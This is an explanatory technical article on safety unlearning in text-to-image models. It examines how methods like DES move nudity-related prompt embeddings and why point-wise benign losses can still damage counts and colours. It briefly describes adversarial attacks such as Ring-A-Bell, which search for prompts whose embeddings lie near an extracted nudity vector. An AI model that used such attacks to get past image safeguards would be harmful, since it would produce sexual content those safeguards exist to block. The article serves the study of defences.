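# How safety unlearning in generative models damages benign outputs: point-wise constraints and the embedding space

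## How a text-to-image model reads a prompt, and where safety unlearning intervenes

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, which include pornography and violence, so the models can produce both. Safety unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a harmful kind of content. Researchers call this concept erasure when the target is one named concept, such as nudity. The main attraction of unlearning is that it avoids training a model again from scratch, which *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) calls "prohibitively expensive". It is also useful for models with public weights, because anyone who runs such a model can switch off an external filter. Demand is unlikely to fade soon, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*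 (2026) bans, from 2 December 2026, the marketing of AI systems that are meant to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards.

Unlearning that stops a model from drawing nudes may also make it draw the wrong number of dogs. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) propose that one family of methods causes such errors because training keeps each harmless prompt near its old position in the embedding space separately, leaving the relations between prompts free to change. Whether this explanation is right depends on how a prompt becomes a picture and which part of the model a given method alters. Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model with public weights that researchers still used as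 their standard test bed in 2026.

### From prompt to picture

The software first cuts a prompt such as "three golden retrievers" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It adds a start marker and an end marker, then pads the result to a fixed length of 77 tokens. A network called the text encoder turns these tokens into vectors. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the encoder is the text half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that a picture and its caption would get similar vectors. The encoder returns 768 numbers for each token, so the prompt becomes a table with 77 rows and 768 columns, called its embedding.

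A row can carry information about earlier words as well as its own. Ethan Smith explains in an undated blog post that each token's vector in CLIP reflects only the tokens up to that point. The row for "three" is therefore identical in "three golden retrievers" and "three vases", while the row for "retrievers" can also carry the number and the colour, as can the row for the closing marker that follows it. Smith suspects that image models come to depend heavily on the late rows, especially the closing marker, and that they handle colours and relations between objects less well as a result.

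The denoising network, which forms the image, receives the full table, with one vector per token. Many other uses of CLIP need only a single vector for the whole text, which software usually gets by "pooling", or keeping only the row at the closing marker. Stable Diffusion v1.4 does not take a pooled vector as input. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) compares model versions and lists a 768-number text input and no pooled text embedding for versions 1.4 and 1.5. The paper's own larger model, also called SDXL, uses a pooled embedding in addition to the per-token vectors.

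The model generates the image in a compressed form. Before training the denoising network, the developers train an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that restores it. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the encoder turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. Generation starts from a grid of random noise. The denoising network is a U-Net, which processes the grid at several resolutions, and it has 860 million parameters. At each step, it estimates which part of the grid is noise, and the sampler removes some of that noise. Yousaf and colleagues use 50 steps in their tests. The decoder then turns the denoised grid into pixels.

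Text enters this loop through cross-attention, a mechanism that Robin Rombach and colleagues brought into these models in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) describes the same arrangement of a prompt matrix that feeds the U-Net at layer after layer. The operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

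Here $Q$ (the queries) comes from the partly generated image, with one row per location. $K$ (the keys) and $V$ (the values) come from the prompt's embedding through two different learned matrices. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each location matches each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns each location's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each location then receives a weighted average of the value vectors. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly describes this as a linear combination of the projected text vectors, weighted by their correlation with the image features.

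Suppose a patch in the lower left gives a weight of 0.7 to "retrievers", 0.2 to "golden" and 0.1 to everything else. That patch then takes in mostly information about dogs and some about the color gold. A single token's weights can be plotted over the image as a map, and these maps tend to match the picture. In *A-STAR* (2023), the maps for "cat" and "bird" fall on the places where the animals appear, and *CoCoNO* (2024) finds the same for a cow and a buffalo. The word "three" presumably has no such location, because the number depends on the layout of the whole image. This may be part of why counts are fragile.

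Keys and values both come from the embedding, so a shift in a token's vector changes where in the picture the token has influence and what it contributes there. This happens in every cross-attention layer and at every step.

One more device matters for what follows. At each step the network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt ($\epsilon_p$) and one with an empty prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

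$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

This is classifier-free guidance. The factor $s$ is the guidance scale, and a higher value makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Yousaf and colleagues used a value of 7.5 in their tests.

### What it means for two prompts to be close

The usual measure of closeness between embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

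$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. For vectors scaled to length 1, cosine similarity and ordinary distance can be calculated from each other, since $\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\cos(a,b)$.

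Two prompts are close when the encoder gives them vectors that point in nearly the same direction. CLIP learned those directions from captions and pictures, and they roughly follow meaning. Yousaf and colleagues illustrate this with a schematic drawing around "three golden retrievers", in which "three dogs" is nearest, "two golden retrievers" is next, and "cat" is far away. In their drawing of the same space after safety training, the points are closer together and "cat" is nearby. These drawings are illustrations, not measurements, but they show why distance matters. The denoising network can use only the difference between two prompts' embeddings to make a picture of three dogs differ from a picture of two.

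The formula compares two vectors, but Stable Diffusion v1.4 represents each prompt as a table of 77 vectors. Measuring the similarity of two prompts therefore requires reducing each table to a single vector, for instance by taking the pooled vector (the row for the closing marker), averaging the rows, or joining them end to end. These methods can give different results, because the row for "golden" may change a lot while the row for the closing marker barely changes. Yousaf and colleagues write each prompt's embedding as one vector and do not state how they obtained it. If they used the pooled vector, their figures describe only one of the 77 rows that the denoising network receives.

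### Three places to intervene

Safety unlearning methods can change the text encoder, change the weights of the denoising network, or leave all weights unchanged and alter the guidance during generation. Nine methods recur in the literature. The descriptions below follow Yousaf and colleagues, except for the contrast between ESD and MACE, which comes from Komaei Koma and colleagues.

| Place | Method | What it does |
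|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Safe-CLIP | Pulls unsafe prompts toward safe counterparts from an outside source |
| Text encoder | SafeR-CLIP | Pulls them toward safe neighbours already nearby in the embedding space |
| Text encoder | AdvUnlearn | Uses adversarial training to steer unsafe prompts toward neutral images |
| Text encoder | DES | Moves unsafe prompts to a distant safe anchor and removes the direction that stands for the concept |
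| Denoising network | ESD | Fine-tunes weights across the network |
| Denoising network | MACE | Edits particular layers |
| Denoising network | RECE | Edits weights, with an emphasis on efficiency |
| Denoising network | STEREO | Erases in two stages, with the aim of resisting adversarial prompts |
| Guidance | SLD | Steers the denoising steps away from unsafe content |

Yousaf and colleagues group SLD with the methods for the denoising network, because it takes effect there. But SLD doesn't change any of the model's weights, and a user can turn it off.

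The part of the model that an unlearning method changes determines what kind of damage is possible. The developers of Stable Diffusion v1.4 kept CLIP's text encoder fixed while they trained the denoising network, so the network learned to work with the vectors of that one encoder. Methods such as DES instead retrain the encoder and freeze the denoising network. Every prompt, harmless or not, then passes through the altered encoder, which may turn "three golden retrievers" into a table of numbers unlike the one the denoising network learned to draw from. Training includes a term meant to keep harmless prompts near their old vectors, and the dispute is over how well that term works.

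ESD and MACE leave the embedding of "three golden retrievers" unchanged. If the picture gets worse, the cause must be in how the altered network uses the embedding, which no measurement on the text encoder can detect. Yousaf and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They describe fine-tuning of the U-Net as separate from the distortions they study, and they do not claim that their remedy applies to it. Changes in the embeddings can therefore explain damage from at most the first four methods in the table, and any similar damage from the other five needs a separate explanation.

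### How researchers score safety

The standard safety score is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that still yield an unsafe image, so lower is safer. An automatic detector flags the unsafe images. For sexual content this is usually NudeNet, an image classifier that finds exposed body parts. Yousaf and colleagues use five test sets: MMA-Diffusion, SneakyPrompt, P4D, Ring-A-Bell and the sexual prompts of I2P. The first four contain adversarial prompts, with wording tuned to get past defences, and I2P contains direct ones.

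On the unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 the attack success rate, averaged over the five sets, is 67.6 percent. The methods differ enormously:

| Method | Average attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4 |
| DES | 1.0 |
| STEREO | 2.5 |
| MACE | 7.4 |
| RECE | 18.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 38.1 |
| SLD | 59.8 |

Retraining the text encoder is evidently no guarantee of safety, since the two best methods and two of the three worst all do it.

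Small gaps in such a table deserve little weight. Ring-A-Bell has only 107 prompts, so DES's 2.8 percent on that set is three images, and one image moves the rate by almost a percentage point. A rate that counts every label from the NudeNet detector will also be stricter than one that counts only genitals and breasts. Yousaf and colleagues report 613 NudeNet detections for the original model on I2P prompts, of which 279 were bellies and armpits.

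Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers use different prompts. Komaei Koma and colleagues report unlearning accuracy, where higher is safer, on 200 nudity-related prompts from the top of I2P. The original model scores 0 percent, meaning it failed on all of them. On the I2P set used by Yousaf and colleagues, the same model produces unsafe images for only 34.3 percent of prompts.

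### Collateral utility loss

Komaei Koma and colleagues point out that a model that returned a black image for every request would pass any erasure test but be useless. An evaluation therefore has to measure both the attack success rate and performance on benign prompts, the requests that ask for nothing harmful. Collateral utility loss is the decline in performance on benign prompts caused by safety unlearning.

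Yousaf and colleagues' lead example includes a prompt for a stated number of vases in stated colours. The original model follows the prompt, but the unlearned model gets the colours or the count wrong. The wrong image still looks normal, and it even has a higher CLIPScore, a common automatic measure of how well an image fits its text. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested models that had undergone nudity removal on a prompt even further from the target of the erasure, "a green banana and a brown dog". Several models left out one of the objects or gave an object the wrong colour.

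The definition compares a model with its own earlier state, which matters because Stable Diffusion v1.4 was poor at such prompts even before unlearning. Yousaf and colleagues measured its original success rate at 36.9 percent on the counting prompts of GenEval, a test that checks objects, numbers and colours one at a time. The original model might also have got the vases wrong with a different random starting grid. One bad picture therefore proves little about unlearning, and measuring the loss requires comparing success rates over many prompts.

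## How safety training moves unsafe prompts and tries to hold benign ones in place

Distorting Embedding Space (DES) is the easiest of the text-encoder methods to follow, and Yousaf and colleagues built their repair on it. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, took the idea from continual learning, where researchers try to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. Keeping the network's internal features near their old positions reduces forgetting, so moving them away might be a way to cause it. DES trains the text encoder to move the embeddings of sexual prompts and keep those of harmless prompts in place, while the denoising network stays frozen.

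### Choosing where an unsafe prompt should go

DES fixes its targets before training starts. The original encoder turns every unsafe and safe prompt in the training set into a vector. For each unsafe vector $u_i$, DES searches all the safe vectors for the one with the lowest cosine similarity, $s_i^*$, and then subtracts the direction of the word "nudity":

$$t_i = s_i^* - \alpha\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

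Here $n$ is the original embedding of "nudity". Dividing $n$ by its length gives a vector of length 1, so DES subtracts a vector of length $\alpha$. Ahn and Jung use $\alpha = 200$.

In the resulting pairs, the target has nothing to do with the rest of the request. For example, a prompt about a runway model in a revealing outfit gets its target from a sentence about a flower-painted van at an eco-village. Several unrelated requests can also have the same target. Three of the 19 examples that Ahn and Jung print share one sentence about zebras at sunset.

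Ahn and Jung chose distant targets because they expected such targets to resist attacks better. They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.5, a close relative of v1.4. The original model has an average attack success rate of 78.04 percent and a CLIPScore of 26.46.

| Target for unsafe prompts | Attack success rate (%) | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar safe prompt | 54.13 | 26.32 |
| Random safe prompt | 44.39 | 25.82 |
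| Least similar safe prompt | 38.50 | 25.75 |
| Least similar, minus "nudity" at α = 100 | 9.10 | 26.00 |
| Least similar, minus "nudity" at α = 200 | 0.52 | 25.52 |
| Least similar, minus "nudity" at α = 300 | 0.30 | 24.87 |

Distance improves safety, but most of the gain appears only once $\alpha$ is introduced. The table can't show how much of that gain comes from the subtraction, because the same $\alpha$ also scales part of the loss for benign prompts.

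### One training step

Training uses the frozen original encoder $T_0$ and a trainable copy $T_\theta$. Each step takes a batch of $B$ pairs, each made of one unsafe and one safe prompt. A tilde marks a vector from the trainable copy.

The trainable encoder first processes the unsafe prompts, and the unsafe loss compares each result with its target:

$$L_u=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(1-\cos(\tilde u_i,t_i)\bigr)$$

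It then processes the word "nudity" by itself. The neutralisation loss compares that vector with $e_0$, the frozen encoder's embedding of an empty prompt:

$$L_n=1-\cos(\tilde n,e_0)$$

Ahn and Jung added this loss to stop attacks such as Ring-A-Bell, which extract a vector for nudity from the encoder and search for prompts whose embeddings are close to it. The guidance formula suggests a second benefit, because if "nudity" and the empty prompt had the same embedding, the two noise estimates would be equal and guidance would have no difference to amplify.

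Finally, the trainable encoder processes the safe prompts. The utility loss compares each one with its original vector $s_i=T_0(p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the safe prompt, and it does so twice:

$$L_s=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Bigl[\bigl(1-\cos(\tilde s_i,s_i)\bigr)+\bigl(1-\cos(\tilde s_i',s_i)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad \tilde s_i'=\tilde s_i+\alpha\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

The total is a weighted sum, with $\lambda = 0.3$:

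$$L=\lambda L_s+(1-\lambda)(L_u+L_n)$$

The optimiser changes the weights of $T_\theta$ slightly to reduce this total, then repeats this with the next batch. The safe prompt in each pair enters the step only through $L_s$ and is not a target for the unsafe prompt.

$L_s$ compares each benign prompt with its own original vector and the fixed "nudity" vector, but never with another benign prompt, so DES uses a point-wise constraint. Yousaf and colleagues summarise the benign losses of this whole family with a simpler formula that has only the first cosine, but they train with the full version.

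The model needs $L_s$ to stay usable. All prompts share the encoder's weights, so an update that moves the unsafe prompts also moves the benign ones unless something holds them in place. When Ahn and Jung trained with the unsafe loss alone, CLIPScore fell to 9.63 and FID rose to 106.34. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better; the original model scores 16.57. Adding $L_s$ brought CLIPScore back to 25.07 and FID to 15.77, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.35 to 1.01 percent.

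The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly $L_s$ opposes it. At $\lambda = 0.1$, CLIPScore was 17.41. At $\lambda = 0.6$, it was 26.41, almost the original value, but the attack success rate had risen to 9.70 percent.

### What the second half of the benign loss does

The second cosine in $L_s$ adds the "nudity" direction to the benign embedding before matching it. Ahn and Jung noticed that benign prompts, even those least like the unsafe prompts, have a positive cosine with "nudity". They wanted to hold clearly safe prompts tightly and give ambiguous ones more freedom. A benign prompt unrelated to "nudity" does start with a larger second term than a related one.

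A larger loss is not always a firmer hold, though. The following analysis is an inference from the formula, not a result that Ahn and Jung report. The first term is zero when $\tilde s_i$ points the same way as $s_i$. The second is zero when $\tilde s_i+\alpha n/\lVert n\rVert$ points that way, which requires

$$\tilde s_i = k\,s_i-\alpha\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}\quad\text{for some } k>0$$

With $k=1$, this is the method DES uses to build targets for unsafe prompts. So the first term keeps a benign prompt in place, and the second pulls it away from "nudity".

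How much the two terms conflict depends on the ratio $\rho=\alpha/\lVert\tilde s_i\rVert$, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the embedding. The simplest case is a benign embedding that is at a right angle to "nudity" and has a fixed length. The last column below gives the rotation from the original direction that minimizes the sum of the two terms.

| Ratio ρ | Second term before training | Best compromise |
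|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 3° |
| 1 | 0.29 | 17° |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.5° |

The two terms conflict seriously when the added vector and the embedding have similar lengths. If the added vector is a tenth as long as the embedding, it barely changes the direction of the sum, so the terms nearly agree. If it is ten times as long, it almost entirely determines that direction. The second term is then large but hardly responds to changes in the encoder, so the first term determines the outcome.

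Ahn and Jung don't give the length of a DES embedding or say which of the 77 rows it contains, so it is unclear whether 200 is long or short by comparison. All the rows joined end to end make a much longer vector than one row, so the ratio of 200 to the embedding's length could depend heavily on which the embedding uses. Training might also avoid the conflict between the two terms by making benign embeddings longer. Cosine ignores length, so the ratio would shrink and both terms could fall together.

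The intended effect occurs for some kinds of drift. At a ratio of 1, the second term resists movement in directions unrelated to both vectors about 1.6 times as strongly for a prompt at a right angle to "nudity" as for a prompt whose cosine with "nudity" is 0.5.

Ahn and Jung also trained a version without the second term. The attack success rate rose from 0.52 to 1.76 percent, while CLIPScore worsened from 25.52 to 25.43 and FID from 15.44 to 15.65. The term mostly improved safety, which fits its role of pulling embeddings away from "nudity". The differences in CLIPScore and FID are tiny, and the paper reports no error bars, so they may be noise.

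### How Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP and AdvUnlearn differ

The other three text-encoder methods choose their targets differently. Safe-CLIP takes them from an outside source, while SafeR-CLIP's nearby targets are close to the opposite of DES's distant ones. Nearby targets may weaken protection against attacks. When a variant of DES used the most similar safe prompt as the target (first row of the table of targets above), CLIPScore barely fell, but more than half of the attacks still worked. This is only rough evidence because the experiment didn't test SafeR-CLIP itself, though SafeR-CLIP's attack success rate is also high, at 35.1 percent.

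AdvUnlearn has a different kind of target, which Yousaf and colleagues call "neutral generation directions". This wording suggests the target lies in the denoising network's output rather than at a chosen point in the embedding space.

It is less certain that all three protect benign prompts one at a time. Yousaf and colleagues write that "most methods" do so, and they give one formula for the group:

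$$L_{\text{util}}=1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\bigl(T_\theta(p_i),T_0(p_i)\bigr)$$

They do not name the exceptions, and DES is the only earlier method whose loss functions they write out. Their claim is most credible for SafeR-CLIP, because Yousaf is also the lead author of that method's paper. For Safe-CLIP and AdvUnlearn, they are summarizing other people's work.

Two departures from the formula would matter. A contrastive loss, which compares each prompt with the others in its batch, would constrain some relations between prompts, so the method would no longer be purely point-wise. A loss that compares the denoising network's outputs for each prompt before and after training would still be point-wise, but it would constrain the picture rather than the embedding. AdvUnlearn's target makes the second possibility plausible. The label is therefore secure for DES, probable for SafeR-CLIP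 and unconfirmed for the other two.

The size of Safe-CLIP's damage to benign outputs is uncertain. Ahn and Jung report a CLIPScore of 25.73 and an FID of 17.49 on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Yousaf and colleagues report 22.3 and 33.40 on v1.4, although the two papers' scores for the unmodified models are almost the same. Yousaf and colleagues followed the implementation of Safe-CLIP described in the SafeR-CLIP paper, so the two groups may have tested different versions of Safe-CLIP. Until someone explains the gap, Safe-CLIP's results are weak evidence of how any particular loss affects benign prompts.

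### Which benign prompts the training data leaves out

A point-wise constraint acts directly only on the prompts in the training set. DES trains on 6,911 pairs from the sexual category of CoPro, a dataset of unsafe and safe prompts. Yousaf and colleagues (2026) trained their method, which adds two terms to DES's losses, on the same number of pairs from the same category. Both methods use two epochs, or full passes through the data, so the encoder processes each benign prompt only twice. With a batch size of 128, that makes 54 updates per epoch and 108 in total.

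The 15 different safe prompts in Ahn and Jung's 19 examples are full sentences about scenes, such as granola bars in a hiker's backpack or beans climbing poles in a garden. None specifies a number of objects or gives different colours to different objects. DES picked these prompts for being unlike sexual ones, so they are not a random sample of the 6,911. Still, they look nothing like the short test prompts on which Yousaf and colleagues compare models, such as a photo of three giraffes or of a white bottle and a blue sheep. The full set may well contain few pairs that differ only in a number, like "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers". If so, the encoder must generalise from other sentences to keep such prompts apart.

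Harmless prompts about bare skin are another likely gap. Ahn and Jung tested captions from COCO, a large set of captioned everyday photographs. The CLIPScore for a shirtless man in a hat making lunch fell from 30.34 to 22.06. But similarity to "nudity" does not explain the whole loss, because the average score fell by 0.84 among the quarter of captions most similar to it and by 0.99 among the least similar quarter. The score for a school bus and a silver car at a railway crossing fell by more than four points.

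The empty prompt may matter more than any of these, because classifier-free guidance uses it for every image. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the noise estimate for the empty prompt has a weight of −6.5. DES uses the original embedding of the empty prompt as the destination for "nudity", but no term in its losses holds the new encoder's embedding of the empty prompt in place. If that embedding drifts, and the image software uses the new encoder for it, every image changes, even those from prompts whose embeddings DES preserved perfectly. This too is an inference from the losses.

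Some of the damage may come from how the dataset labels prompts. One "unsafe" example describes a carnival attraction with distorted figures and shapes, and another describes a women's rights march and uses a slur for the marchers. DES trains the encoder to move both toward unrelated scenes. Better protection for benign prompts would not help a harmless request that the dataset labels unsafe.

### The case for matching prompt by prompt

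Point-wise matching takes little compute. The frozen encoder can process the safe prompts once, before training, and DES then reuses the stored vectors. Ahn and Jung report about 90 seconds of training for the CLIP encoder on a server with A100 graphics cards. A relational loss need not take much more compute, because one matrix multiplication gives the cosines for all 8,128 pairs in a batch of 128 prompts. Compute becomes a real objection only if all 6,911 benign prompts are compared with each other, which makes about 23.9 million pairs.

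A better argument for point-wise matching is that the frozen denoising network learned to generate images from embeddings in particular positions. If training rotated every embedding by the same amount, the similarities between prompts would not change, so a loss that measured only relations between embeddings would be zero. But the network would receive vectors unlike those it was trained on. Point-wise matching would penalise the rotation. Ahn and Jung support their version of the argument with plots in which the benign embeddings stay in place while the adversarial ones move. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances, so the recovery of CLIPScore from 9.63 to 25.07 is much stronger evidence.

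Cosine matching does not constrain a vector's length, so doubling the length adds no penalty. Length still affects the denoising network, because its keys and values grow in proportion to the token vectors. If every benign embedding kept a cosine of exactly 1 with its original, every cosine similarity between benign prompts would also stay the same. In practice the cosines end up somewhat below 1, and the dispute is about how the relations between prompts can change within that error.

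## Why matching prompts one by one leaves their relations free

Yousaf and colleagues object that the usual benign loss "constrains prompts independently". Each prompt's embedding can stay close to its old position while small shifts change which prompts are near each other. They expect the benign embeddings to crowd together (contraction) and prompts' nearest neighbours to change (neighbourhood distortion), so that "cat" might end up beside "three golden retrievers". They call the combination semantic collapse.

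They state this argument in a few sentences and support it with measurements. The geometry is simple to work out and supports a narrower version of the claim.

### Spread is average similarity in another form

Yousaf and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1 and define the spread of $B$ benign prompts as their average squared distance from the mean embedding $\bar z$:

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

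Expanding the square leaves the average squared length of the embeddings minus the squared length of the mean. Every embedding has length 1, so

$$S=1-\lVert\bar z\rVert^2=1-\frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\cos(z_i,z_j)$$

The second step works because the squared length of the mean is the mean multiplied by itself, which pairs every embedding with every other. The double sum also pairs each prompt with itself, at a cosine of 1. If $\bar c$ is the average cosine between different prompts, then $S=(1-1/B)(1-\bar c)$. The first factor cancels in the spread ratio, the spread after safety training divided by the spread before it:

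$$R_s=\frac{1-\bar c_{\text{after}}}{1-\bar c_{\text{before}}}$$

A ratio below 1 therefore means that benign prompts have become more alike on average. The size of the change depends on how alike they were to begin with. For example, a ratio of 0.80 corresponds to a rise in average cosine from 0.5 to 0.6, or from 0.2 to 0.36.

The spread $S$ does not measure which prompts moved where. If "three golden retrievers" and "cat" swapped embeddings, $S$ would not change, but both prompts would produce the wrong animal. Spread therefore has to be used together with a comparison of neighbours.

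### A contraction that costs almost nothing

Suppose that every benign embedding combines a part common to all prompts with a part of its own:

$$z_i=\sqrt{0.5}\,m+\sqrt{0.5}\,e_i$$

Here $m$ and $e_i$ have length 1, each $e_i$ is perpendicular to $m$, and the $e_i$ average to zero. The mean embedding is then $\sqrt{0.5}\,m$, and the spread is 0.5. These weights keep the arithmetic easy and are not measurements of CLIP.

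Now let safety training raise the squared weight of the common part to 0.6 and lower the other to 0.4. The spread falls to 0.4, a ratio of 0.80, which happens to be the figure that Yousaf and colleagues measured for DES. Each prompt's cosine with its old self is

$$\sqrt{0.5\times0.6}+\sqrt{0.5\times0.4}\approx0.995$$

The point-wise loss, one minus this cosine, is only 0.005, and no prompt's embedding has rotated by as much as 6 degrees. Yet the spread has shrunk by a fifth.

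The loss is so small because it grows with the square of the turn. For a small turn of $\theta$ radians, $1-\cos\theta\approx\theta^2/2$, so halving the turn cuts the loss to about a quarter. The angle between two prompts can change in direct proportion to their turns, so as the turns get smaller, the loss shrinks faster than the possible change in this angle.

However, this contraction preserves the order of similarities, so every prompt keeps the same nearest neighbours. For every pair, the gap between the cosine and 1 shrinks by exactly a fifth, so a pair at 0.90 moves to 0.92. Euclidean distances shrink by about 11 percent, since distance depends on the square root of that gap. We can't tell from geometry alone whether this shrinkage makes the denoising network draw two dogs instead of three.

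The contraction in the example also requires coordinated movement, with all the prompts turning toward the same direction. Yousaf and colleagues write of "small independent shifts", but truly independent shifts would increase the spread. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random turns are nearly at right angles to each other and to the existing embeddings. If every prompt's embedding kept a cosine of 0.995 with its original but turned in its own random direction, the cosine between two prompts would be multiplied by about 0.995², or 0.99. The average would drop from 0.5 to 0.495, and the spread would grow by 1 percent. Independent shifts can still change the order of close neighbours.

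Coordinated movement is plausible, because all prompts pass through the same weights and DES subtracts the same "nudity" vector from every unsafe target. But a common push away from "nudity" would at first spread the benign prompts out, because Ahn and Jung found that safe prompts have positive cosines with "nudity", and the push would reduce this shared component. If nothing else changed, the spread would rise until those cosines reached zero, then fall below its starting value only once they became more negative than they had been positive. This is an inference from the geometry, and measuring the cosines of benign prompts with "nudity" after training would test it.

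### How far one pair can move

*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) explains that angles obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, although cosine similarity does not. Angles also give the tightest possible limits on a cosine. If the embeddings of two prompts each turn by at most $\theta$, the angle between them can change by at most $2\theta$.

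Take two prompts with a cosine of 0.90, which puts them 25.8 degrees apart. Suppose each keeps a cosine of 0.95 with its old self, a turn of 18.2 degrees. If they turn directly away from each other, they end 62.2 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.47. If they turn toward each other, they can meet, and the cosine becomes 1. The point-wise loss is 0.05 in both cases. The same calculation for smaller errors gives the following limits:

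| Cosine each prompt keeps with its old self | Point-wise loss | Turn | Possible final cosine of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.6° | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | 5.7° | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 8.1° | 0.74 to 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 18.2° | 0.47 to 1 |

These values are limits, and two prompts reach either one only if they move in exactly opposed directions. If both prompts in the last row turned in random directions instead, their cosine would probably end near 0.81.

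A low average loss does not rule out the last row, though. DES averages the benign loss over a batch of 128 prompts, so an average of 0.005 could mean that every prompt's embedding turned slightly, or that 13 turned by 18.2 degrees while the other 115 did not turn at all. In the second case, the damage would fall on a few kinds of request.

The order of neighbours is even more fragile. Suppose the reference prompt is "three golden retrievers", and its cosine is 0.90 with "three dogs" and 0.88 with "two golden retrievers", so the two angles differ by about 2.5 degrees. If "three dogs" turns 1.3 degrees away from the reference prompt and "two golden retrievers" turns 1.3 degrees toward it, they trade places, at a loss of less than 0.0003 each. A swap between near-ties may be harmless. It would be more worrying if "cat" entered the neighbourhood from far away, but a simple count of changed neighbours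 doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Where the remaining error comes from

Perfect point-wise matching would preserve every angle between the matched prompts' embeddings, and small matching errors would change those angles only slightly. The point-wise loss therefore constrains the relations between prompts, but only loosely. To guarantee that no angle changed by more than one degree, training would have to bring the loss for every prompt below about 0.00004. Damage to benign prompts must then come from error that remains after training, from prompts missing from the training data, or from changes that cosine similarity does not measure.

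Some error will almost inevitably remain. The slope of $1-\cos\theta$ is $\sin\theta$, which is zero when a prompt has not moved. The benign loss therefore does not resist the first movement, and its pull back toward the old position grows only as the prompt turns. The unsafe loss pushes on the same weights from the start. Training settles where the gradients cancel, which for most prompts will be some distance from the old position. In DES, the second half of the benign loss also pulls against the first.

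A developer could shrink the error by giving the benign loss more weight, which would also limit how much the relations between prompts can change. In DES, however, the weights of the benign and safety losses add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. Only some errors substantially change the similarities between prompts. The best argument for a relational loss is therefore that, by targeting those errors, it might protect benign prompts while sacrificing less safety, though the geometry doesn't guarantee this.

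Damage to prompts missing from the training set is a weaker argument for relational losses, because a relational loss computed on the same set would constrain those prompts no more directly than a point-wise loss does. If missing prompts accounted for most of the damage, better training data would be the more obvious remedy.

The small cosine errors in the examples above can explain contraction in DES, but not any contraction in AdvUnlearn. *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) describes AdvUnlearn's benign term as keeping the denoising network's noise predictions for safe prompts close to the original ones. This term matches outputs point-wise, so the embeddings can move a long way as long as the predicted noise for the training prompts barely changes.

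### Changes of length

The remaining loophole is that an embedding can change length. A cosine loss does not penalise this, even though it affects the denoising network. Yousaf and colleagues' spread measure can't detect such a change either, because it first scales every embedding to length 1.

Hu and colleagues tested how much an embedding's length matters. They took prompt embeddings from an unaligned model and either rotated them without changing their length or lengthened them without changing their direction, with the same limit on the size of the change in both cases. They then compared the images generated from the original and altered embeddings.

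For unsafe prompts, direction mattered far more than length. With the limit set at 20, rotation removed 99.3 percent of the exposed body parts that an automatic detector found, while lengthening removed only 35.7 percent. For captions of everyday photographs, both kinds of change altered the images substantially. Hu and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look.

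Benign images are therefore sensitive to embedding length, which a cosine loss leaves unconstrained. It is less clear whether this sensitivity produces wrong counts or colours, because LPIPS would also rise if a model drew three retrievers in a new pose that still matched the prompt. The experiment also changed the lengths directly, and did not measure how much safety training with a cosine loss changes them.

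SafeText, the unlearning method in the same paper, holds safe prompts in place using Euclidean distance, which depends on both direction and length. It preserved benign images much better than a cosine-based loss did, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the role of length. Another possible reason is that the distance is not squared, as they write the loss, so it grows in proportion to a small movement. For an embedding of length 1, a turn of just under 6 degrees adds about 0.1 to this loss, against 0.005 to the cosine loss, and the gradient does not shrink as the embedding approaches its old position. Testing a squared Euclidean loss would separate the two explanations, because it still constrains length but penalizes small movements only weakly.

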